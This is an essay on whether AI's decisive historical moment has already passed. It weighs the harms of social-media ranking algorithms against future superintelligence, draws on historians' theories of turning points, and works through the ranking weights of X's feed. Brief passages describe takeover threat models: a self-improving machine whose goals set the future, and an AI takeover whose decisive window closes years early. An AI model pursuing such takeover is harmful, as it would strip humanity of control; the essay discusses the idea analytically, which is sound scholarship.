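# Has the pivotal moment in AI history already passed?

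## What would make a moment in AI history pivotal?

Historians, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about when AI changed, or will change, the course of human history. Some date the decisive change to about 2016–2019, when fairly simple systems began to choose what billions of people see on their screens. Others expect it to come with superintelligence, a machine not yet built that would be far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking.

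The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known advocate of the earlier date. In the New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) called social media the "first contact" between AI and humanity, and wrote that humanity lost. They argued that the software behind news feeds polarised societies and damaged democracy by picking whatever drew the most reaction. In his later book *Nexus*, Harari wrote that in 2016–17 Facebook's algorithms "were making active and fateful decisions by themselves", much as a newspaper editor does (quoted in the newsletter Monday Morning Memo).

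The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are the main proponents of the later date. In their view, as MacAskill (2020) summarises it in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, someone builds a machine that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and within perhaps days or weeks the machine surpasses all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of the people who control it, then determine the whole future.

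Both camps can accept the same chronology. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet far outdid its rivals at labelling photographs, and for the next decade the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016. By then social media companies were using machine learning to rank what their users saw. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a task from a few examples, followed by ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the AI results of 2026 the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. As of December 2026, superintelligence has not arrived.

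Someone who thinks superintelligence is decisive can accept every harm on Harari's list and still call it a prelude. People who favor the late 2010s can agree that a superintelligence would be far more powerful than a news feed, but think that a public unable to agree on who won an election had already lost something it would need later. Harari has not kept to one date. The 2023 essay called large language models a "second contact" and said that "we can still choose which future we want with A.I." In the Center for Humane Technology's October 2024 conversation *Yuval Noah Harari*, he placed a critical turning point in the present. So much of the disagreement is about what "pivotal" means, and some of it is about which AI people have in mind.

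### The kinds of AI

Narrow AI is AI for one kind of task. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of expert opinion, widens this slightly to "a unique task or class of tasks". Programs that recognise faces are narrow AI, and so are recommender systems, which predict what a user will respond to and rank content accordingly. "Narrow" describes the range of a system's abilities, not how good it is at its task or how many people it reaches.

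Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but people disagree about the exact threshold. Genewein and colleagues set it at matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at matching a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares that definition with press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on another threshold, a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

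Whether AGI has already arrived depends on how it is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks this claim against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was supported only under definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under those based on psychological testing, levels of capability or the efficient learning of new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without data on how much human labour the systems replace. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight. Still, calling the arrival of AGI the pivotal moment does not identify a date unless AGI is also defined.

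Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, and that Bostrom took up the idea in 2014 under the name "superintelligence". Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to need perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo falls far short because it is superhuman in only one domain.

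Transformative AI is defined by its effect, which is to change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That wording goes back to Holden Karnofsky in 2016, but usage varies widely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions, including Allan Dafoe's "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" and one by Michael Horowitz that covers anything between a single narrow task and superintelligence. *Forecasting Transformative AI* used a fifth, AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work.

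Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed to sort out the confusion with three levels. What the levels share is "practically irreversible change", meaning change that no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. AI is *narrowly transformative* if it can change one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed war. It is *transformative* if the change reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity did. It is *radically transformative* if it also shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did. (Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the radical level.)

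A narrow system can therefore be transformative in the weakest sense with no further technical progress. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave AI-driven surveillance as an example, and left open whether machine learning algorithms, once they are everywhere, might even reach the middle level. Harari and his co-authors make a claim of this type when they write that nobody has fixed social media because too many institutions "have become entangled with it". If they are right, at least one domain, public conversation, has changed in a practically irreversible way. Bostrom's claim is about the radical level and beyond, so both claims could be true.

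### Four dates for one event

Even when people agree on the kind of AI and the size of the change, they can pick different dates for the pivotal moment. Suppose a storm cracks a roof tile in March. In June the owner finds a damp patch in the loft and could replace the tile cheaply, but puts it off. By October the joists have rotted through and no repair will save the ceiling, which comes down in January.

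"When did it go wrong?" has four reasonable answers:

- January, the date of the largest visible change.
- March, the date of the event that caused it.
- June, the time when the owner could do most about it.
- October, the time after which the owner could do little except move the furniture.

"The pivotal moment in AI history" is ambiguous in the same way. With social media, the largest visible change might be a bitter election or an outbreak of violence, while the cause might be an engineer's earlier decision to rank posts by the reactions they draw. With superintelligence, the largest visible change would presumably be the machine's arrival or its first months of operation. The cause could be a research result from years before, and the last good chance to affect the outcome could fall anywhere in between. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that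 this chance may end years before any AI holds power.

Harari and his co-authors write that humanity "lost" its first contact with AI, by which they mean a harm that has become very hard to reverse. Bostrom mostly treats the first superintelligence as an event that would set the course of everything after it. A person can believe in both kinds of pivotal moment.

### Pivotal and influential times

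Between March and June, repairing the roof of the house was as cheap as it would ever be, but nobody knew it needed repair. The philosopher William MacAskill has a pair of terms for this.

MacAskill started from a remark by another philosopher, Derek Parfit, that "we live during the hinge of history", a uniquely important period. He found the remark too vague to assess and replaced it with a quantity. The *influentialness* of a time is how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it for later. He took the quantity from a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good a donor does depends on how much the donor spends, how fast the returns to spending diminish, and influentialness, a scale factor for the opportunities of the moment.

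How influential a time is depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the entire future of the human race but had no way of finding this out. The hunter-gatherer lived at a *pivotal* time, since what happened then had an enormous effect on everything later. But the time was not influential, because someone who cannot know which action matters cannot turn resources into expected good.

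A person can also be highly influential without changing anything. MacAskill describes someone in 1910 who knows what Hitler will go on to do, could talk him out of politics, and decides not to bother. Influence also varies between people alive at the same time. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to opportunities that are open to a rich philanthropist elsewhere.

A small calculation shows how much knowledge can be worth. Say the right decision is worth 1 unit of value and the wrong one nothing. Someone with a 60% chance of deciding correctly can expect 0.6 units. If a successor with better information has an 80% chance, the successor can expect 0.8, and it makes sense to give up as much as 0.2 units to hand the decision over. For this reason MacAskill thinks later generations may well be more influential than the present one even if their opportunities are worse.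 (He also doubts, on grounds of probability, that the most influential time of all is now.)

The late 2010s, then, could have been pivotal without being influential. If the ranking software of 2016 did set societies on a new course, whether anyone missed a chance to prevent it depends on what the engineers, executives and regulators of the time could have known, which is a separate question from what the software did. A researcher in 2026 who knowingly passes up a real opportunity to make superintelligence safer is in the same position as the person in 1910.

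### Three perspectives on AI

People also expect different kinds of pivotal moment because they picture AI differently. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, distinguished three perspectives.

The *superintelligence perspective* focuses on a single AI agent, or a few, with abilities vastly beyond those of humans. Dafoe thought it most useful for scenarios with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. It suggests a brief, abrupt pivotal moment in whichever laboratory first builds such an agent. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* traces this expectation of a sudden transition to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, which is a reason for caution about dates but a weak argument against the basic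 idea.

In the *ecology perspective*, a large and varied population of AI systems, rather than a single agent, collectively comes to exceed what humans can do. Some of these systems are like agents, and others are more like services or companies. Dafoe's examples are Robin Hanson's imagined economy of machine minds, in which there was "no discrete event when superintelligence took over", and Eric Drexler's forecast of many superhuman but narrow services. In such a world, there may be no single pivotal day. The closest equivalent would be a period of years in which people hand over so many tasks that they can no longer take them back, and they might recognize it only in retrospect.

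Finally, AI can be seen as a *general-purpose technology* like steam power or electricity, the view closest to that of most economists. On this view, even quite ordinary AI can change how societies work, for example by making surveillance cheap or reducing labour's share of income. Dafoe compares the risks to those of the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to name a person who was at fault or a last moment when someone could have stepped in. A pivotal period here is one in which laws, businesses and habits settle around the technology. The case that the pivotal period was the late 2010s fits this view best.

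Dafoe wrote that the perspectives do not exclude one another, and one of his examples connects the two sides of the dispute. Social media, he wrote, has arguably made political communities less able to work together from agreed facts. If democracies deliberate less competently, they are also less likely to handle advanced AI well. Narrow AI would then be what he calls a risk factor, something that raises the danger indirectly, as smoking does for cancer. A person could believe that superintelligence will decide the future and still think that the most important change in the odds came around 2017. That would require evidence that social media did the damage, which Dafoe claimed only "arguably", and that the damage affects decisions about AI.

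There may also be no single pivotal moment. Genewein and colleagues, a group mostly from Google DeepMind that includes Dafoe, suggest that we may see a series of transformative changes, as AI produces breakthroughs in one field of science and technology after another, rather than one great step change when AGI arrives. They also allow that AGI might matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone. If there is a series of changes, one of them may already have passed while a larger one lies ahead.

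## How do historians and social scientists tell a turning point from its aftermath?

A *turning point* is a short period after which events follow a different long-run course than they otherwise would have. An *aftermath* is the period in which the consequences unfold along a course already set. People easily confuse the two because the largest visible change often comes in the aftermath, as when the ceiling collapsed in the leaking roof example.

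The essay *Turning points* (2008) gives the New Deal as a possible example. Until the 1930s, American government could have carried on in its old pattern. New laws and policies then limited what later governments could do, and going back was much harder. Social scientists call this *path dependence*, the tendency of early choices to become hard to reverse.

### Abbott: a shift between two stable courses

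The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in a 1997 essay that he later reprinted in *Time Matters*, described a turning point as a fairly abrupt move from one *trajectory* to another. A trajectory is a stretch of a life or a history that keeps its overall direction through "large amounts of minor variation," as Abbott puts it in a remark that Wingens and Reiter quote in *The Life Course Approach*. Someone who works for one firm for thirty years may change desks, get a raise and fall out with a manager, and still be on the same trajectory.

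The definition requires a stable period on both sides, so nobody can confirm a turning point while it is happening. When someone loses a job, for example, the dismissal may be the start of years without work or of a three-week gap between similar jobs. Wingens and Reiter conclude that a turning point is an extended period, despite the name, and that people can identify it only in retrospect.

It is harder to say how long to wait before identifying a turning point. Abbott suggested treating turning points as the peaks and troughs of a curve. Legewie and Tucci (2019), in *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories*, point out that an apparent peak may belong to a cycle that will soon reverse. A six-year fall in trust in newspapers, for example, would show a new direction only if trust does not normally rise and fall over periods of that length. Legewie and Tucci add that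 some fundamental changes, such as a move into an entirely different occupation, may produce no peak or trough at all.

A stable aftermath can also be full of upheaval, provided the upheaval keeps pushing in the same direction. *Contexts and Temporalities in Andrew Abbott's Processual Sociology* (Jouvenet, 2018) explains that Abbott regarded change as "the normal nature of things", so for him stability needs explaining.

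### Critical junctures

Abbott's account relies on what comes later. The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), looked instead at what people could do at the time. They defined a critical juncture as a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". The period has to be short compared with the process it starts, so a decade can be a critical juncture if that process lasts a century, but not if it lasts a year.

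On this definition, a juncture is always critical *for* something. A crisis may remake a country's party system but leave its courts and unions mostly unchanged. Likewise, a period might be critical for the news business but not especially important for the control of advanced AI. Others can't check the claim that a period was pivotal until they know what it was supposed to be pivotal for.

Capoccia and Kelemen also argue that a critical juncture doesn't have to end in change. If leaders seriously considered a new course and narrowly rejected it, the period was critical even though everything went back to normal. Capoccia's research on Europe between the world wars compared democracies that collapsed with others that came close to collapse but survived. A historian who studied only the collapses would have trouble telling which decisions made the difference.

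Critical junctures differ from tipping points in that they are brief periods when choices matter unusually much. At a tipping point, pressure that has built up steadily crosses a threshold. The result may look sudden, but it had been growing more likely all along.

Capoccia and Kelemen advise historians studying a juncture to look for the decisions of influential people more than for an accumulation of small accidents. The economist W. Brian Arthur had illustrated the role of accidents with an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Chance decides which side more drivers use at first, and then everyone joins the majority. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that the real history of traffic owes more to governments. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it to much of Europe.

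To compare rival junctures they proposed a score:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the outcome's probability once the juncture is over. T₀ is how long the juncture lasts, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The score rises when the juncture makes the outcome much more likely, leaves it close to certain, or is brief but has a long effect.

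Suppose a year of decisions raises the chance of a war from 10% to 60%, and the war comes ten years later. The score is 0.33 × 2.30, or about 0.76. Now suppose an hour of decisions raises the chance from 90% to 95%, ten hours before the war starts. That score is about 0.11, so the earlier decisions were roughly seven times as critical. Nobody has such probabilities for real cases. Capoccia and Kelemen wanted to spell out what historians already assume when they argue about which moment mattered more, not to have them calculate scores.

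### Perez: from installing a technology to using it

In debates about technology, "turning point" often has a different meaning, taken from the economist Carlota Perez. She divides economic history since the eighteenth century into five technological revolutions, the latest in information and communications technology. Each takes fifty years or more and has two halves. During *installation*, speculators invest heavily, firms build new infrastructure and old industries suffer. During *deployment*, the technology becomes normal practice throughout the economy and its benefits spread. The turning point is the transition between the two. Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez's Deployment Framework?* (2026) describes it as a crash and an institutional crisis that move capital towards practical uses and force governments to regulate.

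A Perez turning point comes decades after the technology itself and mainly changes how a society uses it and who gains. In Perez's terms, then, calling AI a turning point makes it less momentous than calling it a revolution. Battelle reports in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* that Perez does not think AI begins a sixth revolution. Battelle agrees, and suggests that generative AI may instead be the point at which the internet revolution passes into deployment, if it gives society at large, and not only a few rich owners, command of the world's data.

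Perez's turning points are hard to date, even for her. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* treated the dotcom bubble as the turning point of the computer age. As Stratechery recounts, she later included the Great Recession, and in March 2019 she wrote that she saw "the present as the 1930s", with the golden age still to come. That stretches the turning point over nearly two decades, about a third of the cycle. Lebdioui (2025), introducing an interview with her, again called the present a turning point, though in a looser sense that included climate change and inequality. The theory is useful for thinking about the order of events, but not much help in choosing between 2017 and 2027 as AI's turning point.

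### Would it have happened anyway?

The sociologist Randall Collins thought that most claims about turning points were wrong. Collins (2004), in *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, criticized a popular kind of *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if some event had not occurred. He cited Brian Lowe's count of 500 books about historical turning points. About a third concerned battles and wars, about half concerned elections, leaders and religious founders, and only 7% concerned a technology. Collins noted that hardly anyone argues that there would be no modern economy without Henry Ford. He suspected that people know too much about rival firms and simultaneous inventions to believe this, and that they would give up many of their other turning points if they knew as much about the events behind them.

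In 9 AD, Germanic tribes destroyed a Roman army in the Teutoburg Forest. Some writers say that if Rome had won, it would have absorbed Germany permanently. Collins replied that Rome was already fighting too far from home and the costs of controlling distant territory were rising, so if it had not lost there, it would have lost somewhere else a few years or decades later. He compared this to leaves in autumn, which will fall in the next few windstorms if the first does not bring them down, so what matters is how much stormy weather there is.

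Collins made a similar argument about individuals. If Hitler had died in the trenches, Germany after 1918 would still have had many right-wing paramilitary groups, a weak government and conservatives who secretly sent those groups arms. Another authoritarian movement could well have absorbed the rest under a different leader. Decisions also have causes. In the fifteenth century a Ming emperor recalled the admiral Cheng Ho, whose fleet had reached East Africa, and some writers treat this as the moment when China lost its chance to dominate the world. But the fleet cost more than the state could afford, and officials at court wanted it gone. Collins thought a later ruler would have faced the same expense if this emperor had kept the fleet going.

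Collins called such cases *pseudo-turning points*. They change names, dates and places, while much the same structures develop. He estimated from a survey of changes in political borders that a single event could divert the larger pattern for perhaps 30 to 50 years. Social media might have developed in much the same way if Facebook's engineers had never ranked posts by the reactions they drew, because a competitor that also relied on advertising might have ranked them that way a year or two later.

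Collins's own essay contains part of the answer to his argument. He allowed that history may contain real bottlenecks, where several rare conditions have to come together at once. His main example was the sociologist Jack Goldstone's theory that the Industrial Revolution needed a network of experimental scientists to mix with entrepreneurs of similar social rank, and that only eighteenth-century England had this combination. England had it partly because the wind in November 1688 let William of Orange's fleet land, which secured the power of Parliament. Collins thought another society would eventually have found the combination. But he confined his negative verdict on turning points to wars and states, and wrote that scholars did not yet know enough to judge those in the economy or in culture. His figure of 30 to 50 years came from borders, and a technology may not follow the same schedule.

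More importantly, a forty-year delay can matter in itself, as forty years of Nazi rule in Europe would have mattered to the people living under it. A delay can also change which of two events happens first. If social media did weaken democracies in the way Dafoe suggested, just when they had to decide how to handle advanced AI, the damage could have a permanent effect even if it lasted less than fifty years.

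Hindsight is also a problem, because every event has causes, and a sociologist who already knows the outcome can usually find enough of them to make it look inevitable. Capoccia and Kelemen quote the historian Henry Turner's complaint that explanations by impersonal causes give "a spurious air of high probability" to whatever happened. Still, Collins's argument makes it fair to ask anyone who proposes a turning point what would have stopped the same thing from happening soon afterwards by another route.

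### Five tests

These accounts overlap enough to yield five tests: counterfactual dependence, openness beforehand, irreversibility afterwards, a break in trend, and breadth of effect.

*Counterfactual dependence* means that the later course would have been different without the event. García-Montoya and Mahoney, in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), divide this into necessity and sufficiency. To judge necessity, the historian imagines the most similar world without the event and asks whether the outcome still happens. To judge sufficiency, the historian keeps the event, changes other chance circumstances of the time, and asks whether the outcome still happens. They require a critical event to score well above 50% on at least one of these and well above zero on both. The imagined alternative should change as little as possible, and ideally it is an option that the people in charge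 discussed and narrowly rejected. Where a real comparison exists, it is better than an imagined one, because what is hypothetical in one country may have happened in another. The comparison works less well if the second country was watching the first.

*Openness beforehand* means how many outcomes were still possible. Researchers can judge it from minutes, draft laws, close votes and forecasts from the time. García-Montoya and Mahoney measure it by how surprising the event was. If an event occurs in 80% of the worlds that were possible beforehand, its contingency is 20%. An event that every informed person expected may be an important cause, but the turning point came earlier, when the event became predictable.

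*Irreversibility afterwards* is how hard it is to go back. The best evidence is a serious but failed attempt to reverse the change, since a change that nobody has tried to undo may only look permanent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "practically irreversible change" is a strict version of this test.

To identify a *break in trend*, a historian needs a measure that starts well before the supposed turning point and continues well after it. The slope has to change, since a high value alone doesn't show a break. Choosing the measure before looking at the results helps, because with enough measures, at least one will change slope in almost any year.

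*Breadth of effect* is the number of areas of life, places and people that change. Legewie and Tucci look for something similar in individual lives, "spillover between life domains", as when a lost job also ends a marriage. A turning point can be narrow, but breadth helps determine whether it was a turning point in history or only in one field, such as advertising.

An aftermath looks different on each test:

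| Test | In a turning point | In an aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual dependence | Without the event, the later course is different | Without any one event, mostly names and dates are different |
| Openness beforehand | Several outcomes are possible, and some people can choose between them | Most options have gone, and decisions settle details |
| Irreversibility afterwards | Going back becomes much harder during the period | Going back was already hard when the period began |
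| Break in trend | The slope changes | The slope holds, though the total change may be huge |
| Breadth of effect | New areas of life begin to change | More people and places go through the same change |

Some of these tests matter more than others. A period that fails the test of counterfactual dependence is not a turning point, whatever else is true of it. If a trend broke but nobody had a real choice, the period was probably a tipping point. If the options were wide open but nothing changed, it was a near miss.

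### The Industrial Revolution

Some people who write about AI expect a *singularity*, a time when technology changes so fast and so deeply that nobody can foresee beforehand what follows. The statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that this has already happened, in the Industrial Revolution or long nineteenth century, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". Shalizi listed the expected features and found each one in that period: unpredictable growth in technology, a disorienting transformation of human life, the end of old limits of space and time, the merging of people with machines, and vast, constantly expanding inhuman systems that process information, such as markets and bureaucracies.

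The economic historian DeLong (2013) agreed in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. He argued that the years from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities, and that those from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns into which humanity will probably grow. If he and Shalizi are right, news feeds and perhaps even superintelligence are part of the aftermath of the steam engine.

Shalizi called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", and his list mostly measures how large and how broad the change was. The other tests make the picture less tidy, starting with the break in trend. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated how productivity grew in England from 1250 to 1870. Their method relies on the fact that land is limited. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so wages fall unless productivity rises. In its simplest form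 their equation is

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l that of the number of workers and a that of productivity, φ is a constant, and α is how steeply wages fall as the population grows. The Black Death gave them one way to estimate α, because it killed a large share of the workforce for reasons unrelated to wages. Once they knew α, they could treat any rise in wages that population did not explain as a rise in productivity.

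Between 1300 and 1450 plague halved the population, and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to depart from this relationship. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. At 2% a decade, productivity takes about 350 years to double, and at 5% about 140.

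There are two breaks, around 1600 and around 1810. The estimate of the later one is much larger if the model ignores that steam power made land less important to production. Other data give other dates. Bouscasse and colleagues cite one series in which British income per person rises slowly from 1270 onwards, and another in which English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Economists still disagree about when growth began in one of the best-documented countries in the world, so there is good reason to doubt a confident date for a turning point in AI after less than ten years.

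The date of 1600 also limits Goldstone's argument about the wind. William of Orange landed in 1688, so his landing cannot have started a rise in productivity that began almost a century earlier, though it might have kept the rise going or made the later acceleration possible. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking for the origins of growth in developments such as the Reformation, printing, the decline of feudalism and the expansion of trade. Most of these took generations, which makes it difficult to find a brief period when someone could have chosen otherwise. The Industrial Revolution therefore does poorly on openness. The question of counterfactual dependence remains unsettled, since Goldstone predicts a world still living off the land and Collins predicts a similar revolution somewhere else.

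Irreversibility as a test suggests yet another date. Before industry, a spell of productivity growth could raise wages for centuries, but once it faltered, population growth slowly lowered them again. Bouscasse and colleagues found that this effect weakened after 1760 as land mattered less. Before the Industrial Revolution, a population took over a hundred years to recover half of a loss, and by 1860 it would have taken several hundred. Population growth was becoming less able to undo wage gains in those years, which is a good reason to date the turning point to the Industrial Revolution, as most people always have.

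No one disputes that the change was broad, although it spread slowly. DeLong estimated in 2013 that at least a quarter of the world's people still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. The end date is therefore the least supported part of Shalizi's claim. By 1918 going back was already very hard in the industrial countries, but DeLong, who sides with Shalizi, describes the patterns as still forming ninety years later.

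### Electrification and the date of a technology

An invention's main effects can come decades later, as they did with electric power. Paul David made the classic version of this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little. Central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first stations opened.

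The delay had to do with how factories worked. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through long shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a big electric motor and left the shafts in place, which gained them little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. Machines could then stand wherever the work required. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that this made the assembly line possible. But the change required new buildings and engineers who could design them, and a firm with a working steam plant had little reason to hurry.

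On the trend test alone, the turning point of electrification was the 1920s. But by then manufacturers had largely chosen electricity over steam and were working out the consequences, so on the other tests the 1920s were part of the aftermath. Someone who waits for productivity figures may therefore notice a turning point only decades after it has passed. It would have been just as easy to conclude, wrongly, from the flat productivity trend in 1900 that electricity was unimportant.

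Electricity may not even count as a turning point of its own. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Perez's view that it belonged to a wider revolution in steel and heavy engineering, because without cheap steel there would have been no electrical equipment or long-distance cables. AI could likewise be part of a wider revolution in computing and the internet.

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argued that histories of technology should focus on when technologies were used, though they usually focus on when they were invented. An invention can be famous for decades before it matters, and old tools remain important long after people stop writing about them. The German army of the Second World War had rockets but relied heavily on horses. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a related argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), that countries rose above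 others less by inventing general-purpose technologies than by spreading them through many industries. The United States overtook Britain in part by training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

Collins's argument also counts against dating a turning point by use. If a technology is bound to spread once it exists, then its spread is an aftermath, however much changes as a result. The reply is that technologies spread differently in different places. Factory owners had some choice about when and how to electrify, and governments had some choice about who got electricity and at what price. If an invention was coming anyway but people could choose how to use it, the turning point lies in its use. Someone who dates AI this way will care less about laboratory records than about the ranking software that billions of people already had on their phones in 2017. They will also wait to see what people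 do with a superintelligence before calling its invention decisive.

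## Why might the spread of narrow AI in the late 2010s have been the decisive transition?

People who date the decisive change to the late 2010s seldom set out the whole argument. Assembled from its various versions, it has five premises:

1. By the late 2010s, narrow AI systems selected much of what people saw online.
2. Companies built these systems to maximise engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, and not to serve users' interests.
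3. This selection changed people's beliefs, their politics and their institutions.
4. Those changes now limit how well societies can respond to stronger AI.
5. The changes are hard to reverse.

If all five are true, societies will meet superintelligence with the politics and institutions that news feeds left them.

Company documents and published code can largely settle what the systems selected and maximised. The effect on politics is also an empirical question, but it is much harder to answer because that requires knowing what would have happened without the feeds. Whether engagement departs from people's interests is partly a judgement, since someone who spends an evening arguing with strangers may regret it or may have enjoyed it. The claim about stronger AI is mostly a judgement, because nobody can observe how a 2026 without news feeds would have handled it. People can test reversibility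 by trying to undo the changes, but they will still disagree about how difficult that must be before the changes count as irreversible.

The conclusion also assumes, though proponents usually don't say so, that how societies respond will largely determine what stronger AI does to them. Someone who thinks everything depends on whether a few engineers solve a technical problem can accept the other five premises and still reject the conclusion.

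### How a ranking system works

In 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, the default list of posts users see when they open the app. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described it as a standard system of the kind most major platforms use, so it is a reasonable guide to the others. The company, now called X, released a rebuilt version in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026), this version replaced hand-written rules with a model based on Grok, the language model of X's parent company, xAI. In August 2026, X added the numbers that set how much each kind of response counts, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported.

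The software first finds candidate posts. Twitter said in 2023 that users were posting roughly 500 million tweets a day, of which a person would see only a handful. The 2026 version gathers a few thousand posts for each request. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a model picks others from strangers' posts by comparing them with the user's past behaviour.

For each candidate, a second model then estimates how likely this user is to respond in various ways. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, counts about sixty predictions per post. They include the chances that the user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and an estimate of how many seconds the user will look at it.

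The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Each P is the predicted probability of one response and each w is its weight. A predicted viewing time, in seconds, enters the sum the same way. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights.

The feed ranks posts by score, after some adjustments. In the 2026 version, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from a stranger keeps 75%. The software selects 50 posts and shows 35, because a later check for spam and rule violations removes some.

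Finally, whatever the user does next becomes training data. If people reply to angry posts, the model learns to predict more replies to angry posts, and writers who notice which of their posts spread most widely may write more like them. Narayanan considers this feedback loop one of the most important things to understand about a feed, and publishing the code reveals very little about it.

Suppose the software has to rank two posts about local buses. One gives the new timetable, and the other accuses the council of rigging the bus contract. The table applies four of the 2023 weights to invented probabilities for one user. The online *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives the weights for likes and replies, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the weight for negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested". A repost counted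 twice as much as a like.

| Response | Weight | Timetable: chance | Timetable: adds | Accusation: chance | Accusation: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 6% | 0.810 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| **Score** | | | **0.218** | | **0.569** |

The accusation scores much higher than the timetable, although the user is four times as likely to like the timetable and eight times as likely to object to the accusation. Almost all of the difference in score comes from replies. The weight on negative feedback offers some protection. If the chance that the user objects to the accusation rose from 0.4% to 1%, its score would fall to 0.125 and the timetable would rank first.

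Other weights can reverse the order even if the user's behavior stays the same. In August 2026 a like still counted 0.5, but a reply counted only 5, and copying a post's link counted 20. Suppose the user has a 2% chance of copying the timetable's link, perhaps to send it to a relative, and a 0.2% chance of copying the accusation's. On these three responses alone, the timetable scores 0.55 and the accusation 0.365.

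The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of what other users have done, so the 2026 weight of −234 for a report does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as many people concluded. Reports are so rare that a small predicted chance needs a large weight to have any effect. The weights also change often. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives a reply 27 times the weight of a repost rather than 13.5, most likely because Twitter edited the file soon after publishing it.

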